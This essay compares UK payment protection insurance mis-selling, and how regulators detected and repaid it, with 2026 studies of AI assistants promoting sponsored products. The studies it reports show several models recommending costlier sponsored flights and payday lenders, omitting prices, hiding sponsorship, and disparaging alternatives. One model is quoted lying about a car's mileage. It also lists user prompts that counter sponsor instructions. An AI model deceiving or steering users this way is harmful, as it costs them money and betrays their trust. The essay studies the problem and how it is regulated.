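The study-tool test most closely resembles selling people insurance they don't need, because once the model has solved the problem, the user has little reason to pay for a service that would solve it again. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never promoted such a service. But GPT-5.1 suggested payday lenders in 71% of its answers to people in financial trouble, where restraint mattered more. Claude 4.5 Opus, by contrast, sometimes advertised study services but almost never payday loans (0% or 1% of the time, depending on whether it reasoned first).

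In the main test, the average model recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The lower rate for poorer users is somewhat reassuring, because a wasted premium hurts a poor household more, but the models did not protect these users reliably. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. In the booking test, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next brought up the sponsored flight more often with poorer users when the models reasoned before answering.

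### What the models said about the sponsored flight

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, but the models influenced users in other ways. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one about 96% of the time. Since the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost more, an unbiased model would have done so at most half the time.

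On average, models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Models that disclosed the sponsorship more often were not necessarily fairer to the user. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed it in over 60% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in at most 5%, so a regulator that checked only for disclosure would have preferred Grok. But Grok heavily praised the sponsored flight, while Claude hardly ever praised it over the user's choice.

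Assistants may still lie in harder cases. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting for the seller of a used car under instructions that permitted manipulation, told the buyer that the car had done 90,000 km when it had done 150,000. The model also described two minor collisions as "very minor cosmetic bumps". This is a single example from a test with a strong incentive to sell, so we can't infer from it how often such lies occur. But a false answer about mileage is much like a false answer about whether a policy covers the self-employed, because in both cases the buyer relies on the seller for a fact that determines whether the product is worth buying.

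### Were the models just following instructions?

The travel blog View from the Wing criticised the study in a post titled *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. The post argued that because the researchers had told the models to favour sponsors, the results showed that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Grok steers users in practice. It also pointed out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for the traveller.

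The first point is right about what chatbots do today, and the experiment is evidence only that assistants *can* mis-sell. But an operator that wants to sell more insurance will instruct its model to do so. A model that follows those instructions is doing what Alliance & Leicester's advisers did when they followed their training, and following instructions doesn't excuse either of them from the customer's point of view.

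Obedience does not explain all the results either. In the study-tool and payday-loan tests, the instructions told the model to promote the sponsors when "necessary for the user's benefit". A model that followed this carefully would have promoted neither. Models that suggested payday lenders either did not apply this condition or treated a very expensive loan as helpful to somebody already in financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus had the same instructions and declined to suggest them.

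Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or equally for both. Most models shifted their recommendations in the expected direction, but not completely, so some still recommended the expensive flight when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time regardless of whom they were told to serve. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it answered without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often under all three instructions. An operator therefore can't assume that an instruction to put customers first will work, and has to test it on the model it uses.

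A 2026 study by Wadi and Ma also varied whom an AI shopping agent acts for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). That comparison matters for insurance because the same model might serve a bank in one app and a borrower in another. *Selective Elicitation* itself is about a less obvious influence, through the questions an agent asks before it recommends anything. For example, an agent that never asks about a borrower's existing sick pay could recommend payment protection without saying anything untrue.

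*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) varies the sales instructions that an operator gives a customer-service assistant. The assistant gets no sales goal, an open goal, or a goal that it must hide by acting like a neutral adviser. In another version, it is told that it scores 100 points for a sale and nothing otherwise. Each customer mentions either a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, or its opposite. A version about PPI would need to include customers who could not claim on the policy and count how often the assistant checked whether they could.

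### The comparison-table request

*Just Ask for a Table*, the source of the earlier finding about commission rates, repeated the four tests on ten open models and two of OpenAI's. In its tests, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

The researchers then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message:

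| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table first, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

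The last request takes the user little effort, and it worked on every model. On GPT-4o, it eliminated sponsored recommendations, while an instruction from the operator to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%.

But the title overstates the evidence for the table. The successful request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule was nearly as effective by itself. No version of the request included a neutral table but left the choice to the model, so we don't know how effective the table is without the rule.

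Someone who needs to get to Mumbai must buy a flight, and between two similar flights the cheaper one is usually better. Insurance can be declined, however, and the cheapest policy may exclude people in the buyer's job. A user seeking insurance advice would therefore have to ask for the chance and size of the loss, any exclusions that might apply to them, and a table row for buying nothing. This approach also depends on the user thinking to ask.

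The payday-loan result was more worrying. The open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers tested the protective requests only on flights, so it is unknown whether a similar request would help with payday loans. They doubted that a person in financial distress would be able to shop around.

The researchers scored these answers by searching for keywords, including the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". An answer that said "avoid payday loans" would therefore count as promotion. They read 30 answers at random and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to establish that. If one answer in ten were a misread warning, a random sample of 30 would still contain none about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Even a 10% overcount would leave the rate above 80%, so the main conclusion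 would still hold.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Three measurement errors produced some very different numbers in the replication's first attempt. In the first, the model judging the answers had too little room to finish its reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded the answers as unclear and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. In the second, the software looked for some models' answers in the wrong place and stored them as blank. In the third, the judging model had access to the tested model's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and classified the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. This made the rate of hidden sponsorship appear to be 3%, when Wu and colleagues' results implied about 96%.

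The researchers fixed all three faults, but the percentages still depended on which model judged the answers. On the same 1,000 answers, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, an open model called gpt-oss-120b classified 65%, and GPT-4o-mini classified 71%. The effect of the comparison-table request was almost the same with all three judges. The large differences in these studies are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

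One apparent confirmation may be a coincidence. Wu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight (the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends it divided by the chance that it doesn't) as

α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

where c₀ and c₁ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The first term, α, is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. The second measures how much it cares about the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and the third how much it cares about the operator's commission. *Just Ask for a Table* reports an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and treats this as a close match for the original 0.86. But the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities. A value of 0.81 in log-odds is a probability of about 69%. Both numbers are high, but they are not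 especially close.

The two OpenAI models in the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also old. They were the only models that Wu and colleagues had tested too, and GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than the original results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had updated it. Some of the open models were newer, including two that Qwen released in 2026. One of these, Qwen3.5-9B, had the highest rate of all, so the problem persisted in at least one newer model.

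### Persuading people to choose a sponsored book

Those tests measured what models recommended, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured whether people followed the recommendations. The researchers asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, a fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored, at random. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

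| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

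(The last column is an average score for accuracy, in which people who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Chance alone would give 20%, so moving books up the list did little. The instruction to persuade accounted for most of the effect. All five models followed it, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had refused to promote payday loans, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Promoting novels but not payday loans seems reasonable, since a novel harms nobody. An £80 warranty is somewhere between the two in potential harm, and a model that refuses to promote only clearly harmful products might treat it more like the novel.

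The models persuaded people partly by making the alternatives sound worse. They added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. They also described unsponsored books less enthusiastically. These two differences were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally. The models rarely made things up. With insurance, the alternative is often to buy nothing and rely on savings. An assistant could list everything that might go wrong with that plan while barely mentioning the policy's exclusions.

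The chatbot changed which book people chose, but there is no sign that it made more of them prefer a book to money. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Similarly, the FCA's late insurance offers led shoppers to pay more but did not make them more likely to buy. However, Salvi and colleagues told the models to promote particular books, not to talk people out of taking the dollar. An insurer would have every reason to have its assistant persuade customers to buy insurance rather than keep their money.

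The experiment also gives a little evidence on the fifth condition, late discovery. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep theirs fell by about five percentage points. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, perhaps rightly, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. A borrower who learned that their policy had never covered them would have much more reason to regret buying it.

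Salvi and colleagues note that their results may not apply to financial products. The closest evidence for those is the experiment by Greubel and colleagues described earlier, in which a chatbot steered many people to the worse of two index funds. Together, the two experiments make it likely that an assistant could steer a customer between two similar policies. Neither experiment tested whether an assistant could sell insurance to someone who had not been thinking of buying any.

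### What a label can do

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Even a 12-point fall would have left the share far higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page.

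This fits the experiments on human advisers, in which people told about a conflict of interest discounted the advice too little. A label on a book shows the reader that somebody paid to promote it, but not that the chatbot has just given three reasons to doubt every other book.

Xu and colleagues propose separating advertising from advice. Their system first writes an ad-free answer, then places labelled, pre-written ads between the paragraphs. The operator can check the ads in advance, and advertisers can't alter the advice. Given how little the neutral chatbot influenced book buyers, this should remove most of the danger that Salvi and colleagues found. It should also suit users better than hidden promotion. In Xu and colleagues' small survey of 48 people in April 2025, only 4.2% found ads in chatbot answers acceptable, and worries about trust or objectivity appeared in more than a third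 of the responses.

However, separating ads from advice would not remove the point-of-sale advantage. The system is designed to put each ad beside the most relevant paragraph, so an ad for payment protection would go next to the paragraph on loan repayments. The borrower would see it while thinking about the loan, as PPI customers did, though with impartial advice above it.

Labelling also works only if the answer contains an identifiable advertisement. Qiu and Mei point out that advertisers could pay to change how an answer frames a whole category of product, without naming any brand. If warranty sellers as a group paid for answers that dwelt on the cost of repairs, the answer might contain no advertisement to label. Qiu and Mei found no major company that publicly offers this. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare the answer with what the model would have said without the payment.

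Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that when ads reach an assistant through outside tools, the data itself should include the label, the advertiser's name and the commercial relationship. The user's app could then display the label even if the model left it out. The researchers also found that tools changed their ads when the user seemed ready to buy, but did not disclose any more about those ads.

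### A shop's own sales assistant

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that helps a buyer reach a decision from one that represents a merchant. Both should give much the same answer when the product suits the buyer, but their answers diverge when it doesn't, and the merchant's assistant then has to be willing to lose the sale.

Some evidence suggests that an operator can train an assistant to sell without obvious misconduct. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of Javo, a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, about the same as human sales staff (81%) and more often than a general-purpose AI agent (61%). Auditors found prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of Javo's messages and unsupported claims in 0.15%, compared with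 unsupported claims in 0.56% of the general-purpose agent's messages. Javo's conduct was better than what the FSA found at many PPI sellers.

The trial also checked whether customers regretted their purchases. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without any agent, and complaints per 1,000 visitors were 0.18 and 0.20 respectively. These are sensible measures for goods that people can unpack and try. They would be much less informative about insurance, because a customer cannot try out a policy to find out whether it is useless.

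## How regulators detected PPI mis-selling and repaid customers

PPI customers could not try out their policies either, and few of them complained at first. Regulators therefore had to find the mis-selling in other ways, each of which revealed only part of it.

### What each method could see

Citizens Advice gave the first formal warning about PPI in September 2005, when it made a super-complaint to the Office of Fair Trading based on cases from its advice bureaux. A super-complaint lets certain consumer bodies ask the authorities to examine a whole market, and the authorities must reply within 90 days. Debt advisers meet customers whose claims insurers have refused, whom an inspector at a bank would never see. But they meet only people in difficulty, so they could not tell how many sales had gone wrong. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred PPI to the Competition Commission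 in February 2007. The Commission took almost two more years to report.

According to the FCA, its predecessor, the FSA, knew of possible problems with PPI when it took over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005, but expected its new rules to solve them. It checked firms later that year and found significant shortcomings at many of them. Between 2006 and 2008 it reviewed every part of the market, partly through large mystery-shopping exercises, and published three more sets of mainly disappointing findings.

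Mystery shoppers pose as customers and record what the seller tells them, as the researchers' shoppers did in India. They hear the sales conversation, which may be worse than the firm's paperwork suggests. A few visits are enough to reveal a common fault. If half of a firm's sales conversations contain the fault, the chance that ten visits all miss it is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5^10). If one conversation in twenty contains it, the chance is about 60%. Mystery shopping also can't reveal faults in past sales, and firms had made about two thirds of PPI sales before the FSA took charge.

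Enforcement investigators could examine a firm more closely, because they could demand its scripts, training material and call recordings. The FSA took action against 28 firms and seven individuals, but each case was slow and covered a single seller.

| Method | What it could show | What it tended to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Super-complaint | Refused claims and the debts that followed | How common the problem was |
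| Reviews of firms | Procedures, training and sales records | Anything said but not recorded |
| Mystery shopping | What sellers told customers | Rare faults, past sales and what happened when customers claimed |
| Enforcement cases | One firm's conduct in detail | Firms the FSA did not investigate |
| Customer complaints | Past sales, including those from before 2005 | Customers who never realised there was a problem |

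By the end of 2005, the FSA had good evidence of bad selling from its own work and from Citizens Advice. Yet firms went on selling single-premium policies for more than three years. The delay had more to do with how regulators responded to the evidence than with a lack of it.

### Why warnings and fines failed

The fines were small compared with the revenue from sales. The first, in September 2006, was £56,000 for a mortgage broker, Regency Mortgage Corporation. Even Alliance & Leicester's £7 million fine came to about £33 per policy, while customers had paid an average of £1,265 for each one. If the bank kept two thirds of the premium, as the largest sellers typically did, it earned more than £800 per policy.

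At those rates, a bank that knew it would be fined would still have made money by continuing to sell, leaving aside any compensation it had to pay. In practice, no bank could be sure it would be fined, and any fine would come years after the sales bonuses.

Warnings were even weaker. The FSA's published updates listed failings common across the market, which gave an individual bank little reason to improve its selling before its rivals did. A bank that did so would have lost income, and could also have lost loan customers if it had been using PPI profits to keep its interest rates low.

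The industry eventually paid about 3,000 times as much in compensation as the £12.6 million of fines in the FSA's first 24 cases. If banks had expected in 2004 to pay that much, they would surely have sold PPI differently. But they paid most of it after 2011, when many of the managers who had set the sales targets had presumably moved on.

The FCA said it had learned to examine how firms make profits and pay their staff, and to restrict products where necessary, instead of relying on firms to respond to criticism. It took this newer approach in 2024, for example, when it suspended sales of GAP insurance.

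### Stopping the sales

In early 2009, five years after PPI sales had peaked, the FSA persuaded the industry to stop selling single-premium PPI immediately, without waiting for a new rule. According to the FCA, extensive selling of PPI ended then, although some firms continued to sell regular-premium cover to narrower groups of customers.

The Competition Commission went further in its final report of January 2009, proposing to ban single premiums and to stop lenders from selling any PPI during the credit sale. The second ban was aimed at lenders' point-of-sale advantage, which would have remained if only single premiums had been banned.

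After Barclays appealed, the Competition Appeal Tribunal sent the sales ban back to the Commission in October 2009. The Commission spent another year weighing the ban against the convenience customers would lose. It kept the ban in its October 2010 report and issued the order in 2011.

The 2011 order banned single-premium PPI. It also barred lenders from selling PPI before or during the credit sale and from offering it for seven days afterwards, though a customer who came back unprompted could buy it after 24 hours. Providers also had to publish their claims ratios, give customers a personal quote and send them a yearly review or reminder. Those with more than £60 million a year in PPI sales had to carry out their own mystery shopping.

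The main lenders had largely stopped selling PPI by the time the sales ban took effect in April 2012, so the ban's effect is almost impossible to measure. The two-day delay for GAP insurance cut add-on sales by roughly a fifth. It is better evidence of what separating the sale of insurance from the sale of the main product can do, because dealers were still keen to sell GAP insurance when the FCA imposed the delay.

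### Why the CMA revoked the orders

The CMA launched its review of 33 old market remedies in January 2026 and revoked the PPI order that November. In its provisional decision in August, it gave three main reasons for removing the order: the market had shrunk greatly, the remaining policies were mostly stand-alone products that customers could find on price comparison websites, and the FCA had since introduced its own rules. Those rules require firms to check that insurance is fair value and to provide a standard summary of each policy, and they ban firms from selling cover through pre-ticked boxes.

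All four organisations that commented on the PPI order wanted it removed. They were two trade bodies (the Association of British Insurers and UK Finance) and two PPI providers (Aviva and Lloyds). Three of them complained that the compulsory annual review made it hard to present information in an engaging way. The CMA lists no response on PPI from a consumer group.

The closest thing to an objection came from two challenger banks. UK Finance said that most of its members shared its position, but that these two wanted the CMA to consider the importance of maintaining competition if it released the remedies. The comment covered several banking remedies and was not specifically about PPI.

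The CMA's reasoning is weakest in its failure to discuss the ban on selling PPI during the credit sale, which the chapter on PPI omits even though it describes the order's requirements on information, refunds and compliance. Comparison websites make it easier to find a rival policy, but they do much less for a borrower who first hears of the insurance from the lender halfway through a loan application. The three FCA rules do not stop a lender from raising it then. The market also shrank while the ban was in force, so the decline is poor evidence that the ban is unnecessary.

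A revival of old-style PPI still seems unlikely, because lenders remember what it cost them and the FCA can act quickly against a product it objects to. The more realistic risk is a similar product under another name, which the old order might not have covered anyway.

The 2005 order on extended warranties, which the CMA revoked on the same day, was milder. Shops had to display the price and length of a warranty, make clear that it was optional, keep the offer open for 30 days and allow customers to cancel for a full or partial refund. They could still sell warranties at the till. When the Office of Fair Trading looked again in 2012, shops still made about two thirds of warranty sales, and customers still did little shopping around.

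The CMA justified removing the warranty order by citing stronger consumer law, the FCA's regulation of most warranties as insurance, better information online and a fall in the share of people buying them. Whether that share fell depends on the starting date. The share of adults with a warranty fell from 12% in 2020 to 10% in 2024, but the number of policies rose from 4.1 million in the FCA's 2017 survey to 5.7 million in 2024. The UK has about 50 million adults, so at most around 8% held a warranty in 2017. Warranties may therefore have been more common in 2024 than in 2017.

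Argos and the warranty provider Domestic & General supported removing the order. The electrical retailer Currys wanted it amended instead, although in its *Competition and Markets Authority Strategic Review Consultation Feedback* (2026) it welcomed the review as a step towards less regulation.

Also on 4 November, the CMA released Argos and Currys from their 2012 promises to fund a warranty comparison website and regular mystery shopping. The PPI order ended the same day, so compulsory mystery shopping stopped for both PPI and warranties.

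### The complaint rules and the court challenge

Bans on future sales did not help people who already had policies. In August 2010 the FSA published rules on how firms should judge PPI complaints and calculate compensation, together with its list of common sales failings. Firms also had to look for recurring faults in the complaints they received, take them into account in later cases, and consider contacting affected customers who had not complained.

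The British Bankers' Association and a lender, Nemo Personal Finance, applied for judicial review that October. They argued that a firm that had followed the detailed sales rules should not owe compensation for breaching the FSA's broad principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly. They also argued that Parliament had given the FSA a separate power to set up industry-wide reviews of past sales, and that the FSA could not bypass this power by using complaint rules. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge on 20 April 2011, and the banks did not appeal.

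The case delayed compensation for many customers because firms put their complaints on hold while it lasted. To clear the backlog, the larger firms made "goodwill" payments to more than 90% of complainants, whether or not the complaints had merit.

### How a firm judged a complaint

Once firms began assessing complaints individually, the rules required roughly the following steps:

1. The firm gathered the evidence, including the customer's own account. It could not dismiss that account merely because the paperwork was missing or said something different.
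2. It decided whether it had failed the customer during the sale, taking into account any faults it had found in similar sales.
3. It asked what the customer would have done if the sale had been fair. Where the sale was substantially flawed, for example because the seller had implied that PPI was compulsory, the firm had to presume that the customer would not have bought the policy unless the evidence showed otherwise.
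4. It calculated what would put the customer back in the position they would otherwise have been in.

The presumption in the third step mattered because few people can prove what they would have decided in a bank branch ten years earlier. Without it, firms could have admitted a bad sale and still refused to pay.

In the first section's example, single-premium PPI on a £5,000 loan cost the borrower £1,275 over five years, including interest. The firm refunds that sum and usually adds simple interest of 8% a year from the date of each payment. If the firm settles the complaint five years after the loan ended, the borrower made the payments about seven and a half years earlier on average, so the added interest comes to about £760 before tax and the total to about £2,035. If it settles ten years after the loan ended, the interest is roughly as large as the refund.

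If the loan is still running, the firm must also remove the rest of the premium from the debt. After two years, the borrower would get back the £510 they had paid, plus about £39 in interest, and the firm would take about £658 off the loan. Firms could deduct any claims the insurer had paid.

Firms could also pay less if the evidence showed that the customer would have bought regular-premium cover instead. The rules assumed that such a policy cost £9 a month for each £100 of monthly benefit. Covering the borrower's ordinary repayment of £106.24 would have cost about £574 over the five years, so the refund would fall from £1,275 to about £701, plus interest. A firm that applied this rule too readily could cut its payment by almost half and still record the complaint as upheld.

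Firms made a less obvious error when loans had been refinanced. Suppose the borrower replaces the loan after two years with a new five-year loan at the same interest rate, and the £658 still owed on the old premium is added to the new debt. Repaying that £658 with interest costs about £839, less any refund on the old policy. If the firm refunds only the insurance sold with the second loan, the borrower loses that money. The FCA found that even some firms that mainly treated complainants fairly did not fully account for such chains of loans.

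### How regulators caught unfair rejections

The firms that had mis-sold PPI were the first to decide customers' complaints. A customer who disagreed with a firm's decision could take the case for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay.

The FCA used firms' uphold rates as a warning sign. As the larger firms stopped making goodwill payments, their average uphold rate fell to 60% by late 2012, and some firms' rates fell further. A firm with a low rate isn't necessarily being unfair, because it may have received weak complaints. The ombudsman's overturn rate, the share of firms' decisions that it changed in the customer's favour, helps to show whether a firm is being unfair, because the ombudsman should usually agree with a firm that rejects only weak complaints.

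In late 2011 the ombudsman overturned an average of 88% of the decisions it reviewed. A year later the average was down to 60%, and by late 2013 it was 56%. Many of the 2011 cases probably concerned earlier rejections, which may explain why the rate was so high in a year of generous payments.

Comparing firms by their overturn rates can be misleading, because some kinds of PPI had been sold worse than others. During 2012 and early 2013 the ombudsman overturned around 60% of firms' decisions on mortgage PPI, 70% on credit cards, 80% on secured loans and nearly 90% on unsecured loans. At those rates, a firm with four fifths of its cases about unsecured loans and the rest about mortgages would have about 84% of its decisions overturned. A firm with the opposite mix would have about 66% overturned, even if it handled complaints just as badly.

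Customers had taken just over a million cases to the ombudsman by mid-2014, equivalent to about a quarter of the roughly 3.9 million complaints that firms had rejected. If the ombudsman overturned 60% of them, then at least 15% of all rejections were wrong, even if every customer who didn't go to the ombudsman had a bad case. This estimate is approximate because some cases were about the amount offered, and firms sometimes settled large batches by agreement. Under pressure from the FCA, firms agreed to look again at a much larger number, 2.5 million complaints that they had rejected or perhaps underpaid.

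As well as looking at the numbers, the FCA read samples of complaint files at 18 medium-sized firms and judged that 12 posed a high risk to customers. It also made some firms pay for outside consultants to examine their decisions, and asked senior executives to confirm in writing that they had fixed the problems.

In 2015 the FCA fined two banks for mishandling PPI complaints. It fined Lloyds £117 million because staff handling complaints in 2012 and 2013 had assumed that the bank's sales processes were sound unless told otherwise. It fined Clydesdale Bank £20.7 million. Staff there had altered printouts sent to the ombudsman to make it look as if the bank held no relevant records. Independent appeals are a good check on a firm's judgement, but they work poorly when the firm controls the evidence and is willing to falsify it.

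### Letters to customers who had not complained

By August 2014 firms had promised to write to more than five million customers who were at high risk of having been mis-sold PPI but had not complained. They had sent about 3.2 million of these letters. Of all the letters promised, 58% were about single-premium policies on unsecured loans and 33% were about credit card PPI.

About 35% of recipients complained, which is high for this kind of mailing. Firms upheld around 90% of those complaints, compared with about 65% of other complaints, so the letters had reached people with valid complaints. If the same rates held for all five million, there would be roughly 1.6 million successful complaints, many from people who might never have come forward otherwise.

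The same figures also show the weakness of relying on customers to complain. Nearly two thirds of these high-risk customers did not respond. Some may have remembered choosing the insurance freely, and others had perhaps moved house or mistaken the letter for junk mail. If half of those who did not respond had valid complaints, the mailing would have left about 1.6 million people without compensation, as many as it helped.

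In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards urged the regulator to consider writing to every identifiable PPI customer. The FCA thought this might be disproportionate so late in the process. The proposal would also have helped the banks, because a letter explaining the problem could start a three-year time limit on complaining.

### The deadline and the final bill

Some in the industry preferred a single deadline for complaints. The FCA eventually agreed and set it for 29 August 2019. The firms paid for a two-year campaign to publicise the deadline.

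The FCA reports that 32 million people recognised the campaign. Firms received 3.7 million complaints in its first ten months and 8.9 million in the last fourteen, including 1.4 million in the final month. Together these made up nearly two fifths of all PPI complaints, and they came some 15 years after sales had peaked. People also sent firms 46.7 million enquiries asking whether they had ever had PPI. That is more than the number of policies usually said to have been sold, though one person could send enquiries to several banks.

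These enquiries helped the many customers who could not complain about a policy because they did not know they had one. The FCA got firms to accept enquiries up to the deadline and automatically turn any that uncovered a policy into complaints. By the time of the FCA's final report, more than a million people's enquiries had become complaints this way.

Firms received over 32.4 million complaints and paid more than £38 billion, an average of nearly £1,200 per complaint, including complaints that led to no payment. They paid redress in more than 80% of cases where the complainant had held a policy. Most payments were for mis-selling, and the rest mainly returned part of an undisclosed commission, following the *Plevin* judgment.

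Customers recovered less than £38 billion of their £44 billion in premiums, because the £38 billion in redress also included the interest on the loans and years of added interest. Not everyone with a claim was paid. The deadline prompted many people to complain, but those who missed it lost the ordinary right to do so.

### Claims firms and unfounded complaints

Claims management companies offered to handle complaints in return for part of the compensation. These companies' advertising reached people whom the banks and regulators had not, and the FCA used information from the companies when supervising the banks. But customers could complain for free, and those with straightforward cases gained little by paying for help.

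In 2016 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that claims firms had received £3.8 billion to £5 billion of the £22.2 billion in PPI compensation paid between April 2011 and November 2015. In 2018 Parliament capped their PPI fees at 20% of the compensation, plus tax. The borrower owed £2,035 would have paid about £611 to a firm charging 25% plus tax, or £488 under the cap. The higher fee would have used up most of the interest meant to make up for the wait.

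To help customers check the sums, several banks enclosed a pamphlet by Which? and MoneySavingExpert with their compensation offers. Simpler forms and earlier letters might have saved customers more money than the cap on claims management companies' fees did, because customers would have had less reason to hire one.

Claims firms also had little to lose by submitting weak complaints in bulk. Some complaints came from people who had never held PPI, which a bank could usually confirm from its records. Complaints about properly sold policies were harder to identify. The ombudsman often disagreed with banks' rejections, so a rejection is not good evidence that a complaint was unfounded. The goodwill payments of 2011 must also have gone to some people who had no real case. The number of unfounded complaints could therefore be higher or lower than the number rejected.

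Firms generally paid a fee of several hundred pounds for each case that went to the ombudsman, even if they won. They could save money by settling small, weak complaints, which gave claims firms another reason to submit them. The fee was a reasonable way to discourage careless rejections, but firms that had done nothing wrong bore some of the cost.

### Complaints or automatic review

An automatic review would have avoided many of these problems. The firm examines its past sales and repays the customers it finds were treated unfairly, so customers don't have to realise that anything went wrong to get their money back. Regulators have tried versions of this with other products.

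Banks had sold interest-rate hedging products to small businesses alongside loans, as protection against rising rates. When rates fell sharply, many businesses faced large payments and high exit charges. Under agreements with the FSA from 2012, banks reviewed these sales themselves, and an independent reviewer checked each decision. A business had to complain only if it had bought the simplest kind of product. The FCA put redress at £1.2 billion between May 2013 and August 2014, and the eventual total was about £2.2 billion.

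However, the review left out around a third of the sales because the FSA's test classed the customers as sophisticated. John Swift's independent review of the exercise, published in 2021, criticised that decision. An automatic review can therefore also miss people, and whoever sets its rules decides who is left out. Individual checks were also feasible because banks had made only tens of thousands of hedging sales. Checking 45 million PPI policies in the same way would have required a very large number of reviewers.

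Card protection was closer to PPI in numbers, with about seven million customers. The company CPP, and banks that introduced customers to it, sold insurance against losses from stolen cards, though the banks already had to cover most of those losses by law. Customers voted on a compensation scheme and the High Court approved it. Customers still had to return a claim form, but they did not each have to build a case. The policies cost only around £35 a year, so far fewer people would probably have made a full complaint.

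Which approach works better depends on where the evidence is. A bank can tell from its own files how much commission it took, and perhaps that it sold unemployment cover to someone whose loan application listed them as self-employed. But the files don't show whether the seller applied pressure or the customer already had generous sick pay. A review of PPI records could have caught the faults visible in the files automatically, leaving customers to complain about the rest. The review might have failed for the oldest policies, because firms had often destroyed the records.

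The FCA has chosen an industry-wide compensation scheme for motor finance, where lenders paid car dealers commission that many borrowers did not know about. Under some arrangements, dealers earned more by charging a higher interest rate. Most of the evidence should be in the lenders' files, so motor finance suits a review better than PPI did. Under the FCA's October 2025 proposals, lenders would assess existing complaints automatically and invite other affected customers to join.

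People who complained early have still faced a long wait. In December 2025, the FCA again extended the deadline for answering their complaints. The FCA's *PS26/3* (2026) then gave lenders until 30 June 2026 to prepare for loans taken out from April 2014, and until 31 August for older loans, whose records are presumably harder to find. Three weeks before the June deadline, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that the banks were not prepared, according to Norman's *Banks 'not ready' for motor finance scheme, says City watchdog* (2026).

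## How mis-selling by an AI assistant could be detected and repaid

PPI customers knew which lender to complain to, but someone who buys a useless policy on a chatbot's advice may have nobody to complain to. The insurer may have said nothing misleading, the lender may never have seen the conversation, and the chatbot's developer may fall outside the FCA's rules.

### Who answers for the advice

The legal position is clearest when a bank or insurer runs the assistant. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial goals. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out what it expects of companies that offer AI agents in financial services. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that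 a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it.

So if a bank's assistant wrongly tells a self-employed borrower that a policy will cover them, the bank can't pass the blame to the model's developer. The borrower can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as PPI customers did. This responsibility is uncomfortable for firms, many of which told the FCA's Mills Review that they had little insight into, or control over, the models they bought.

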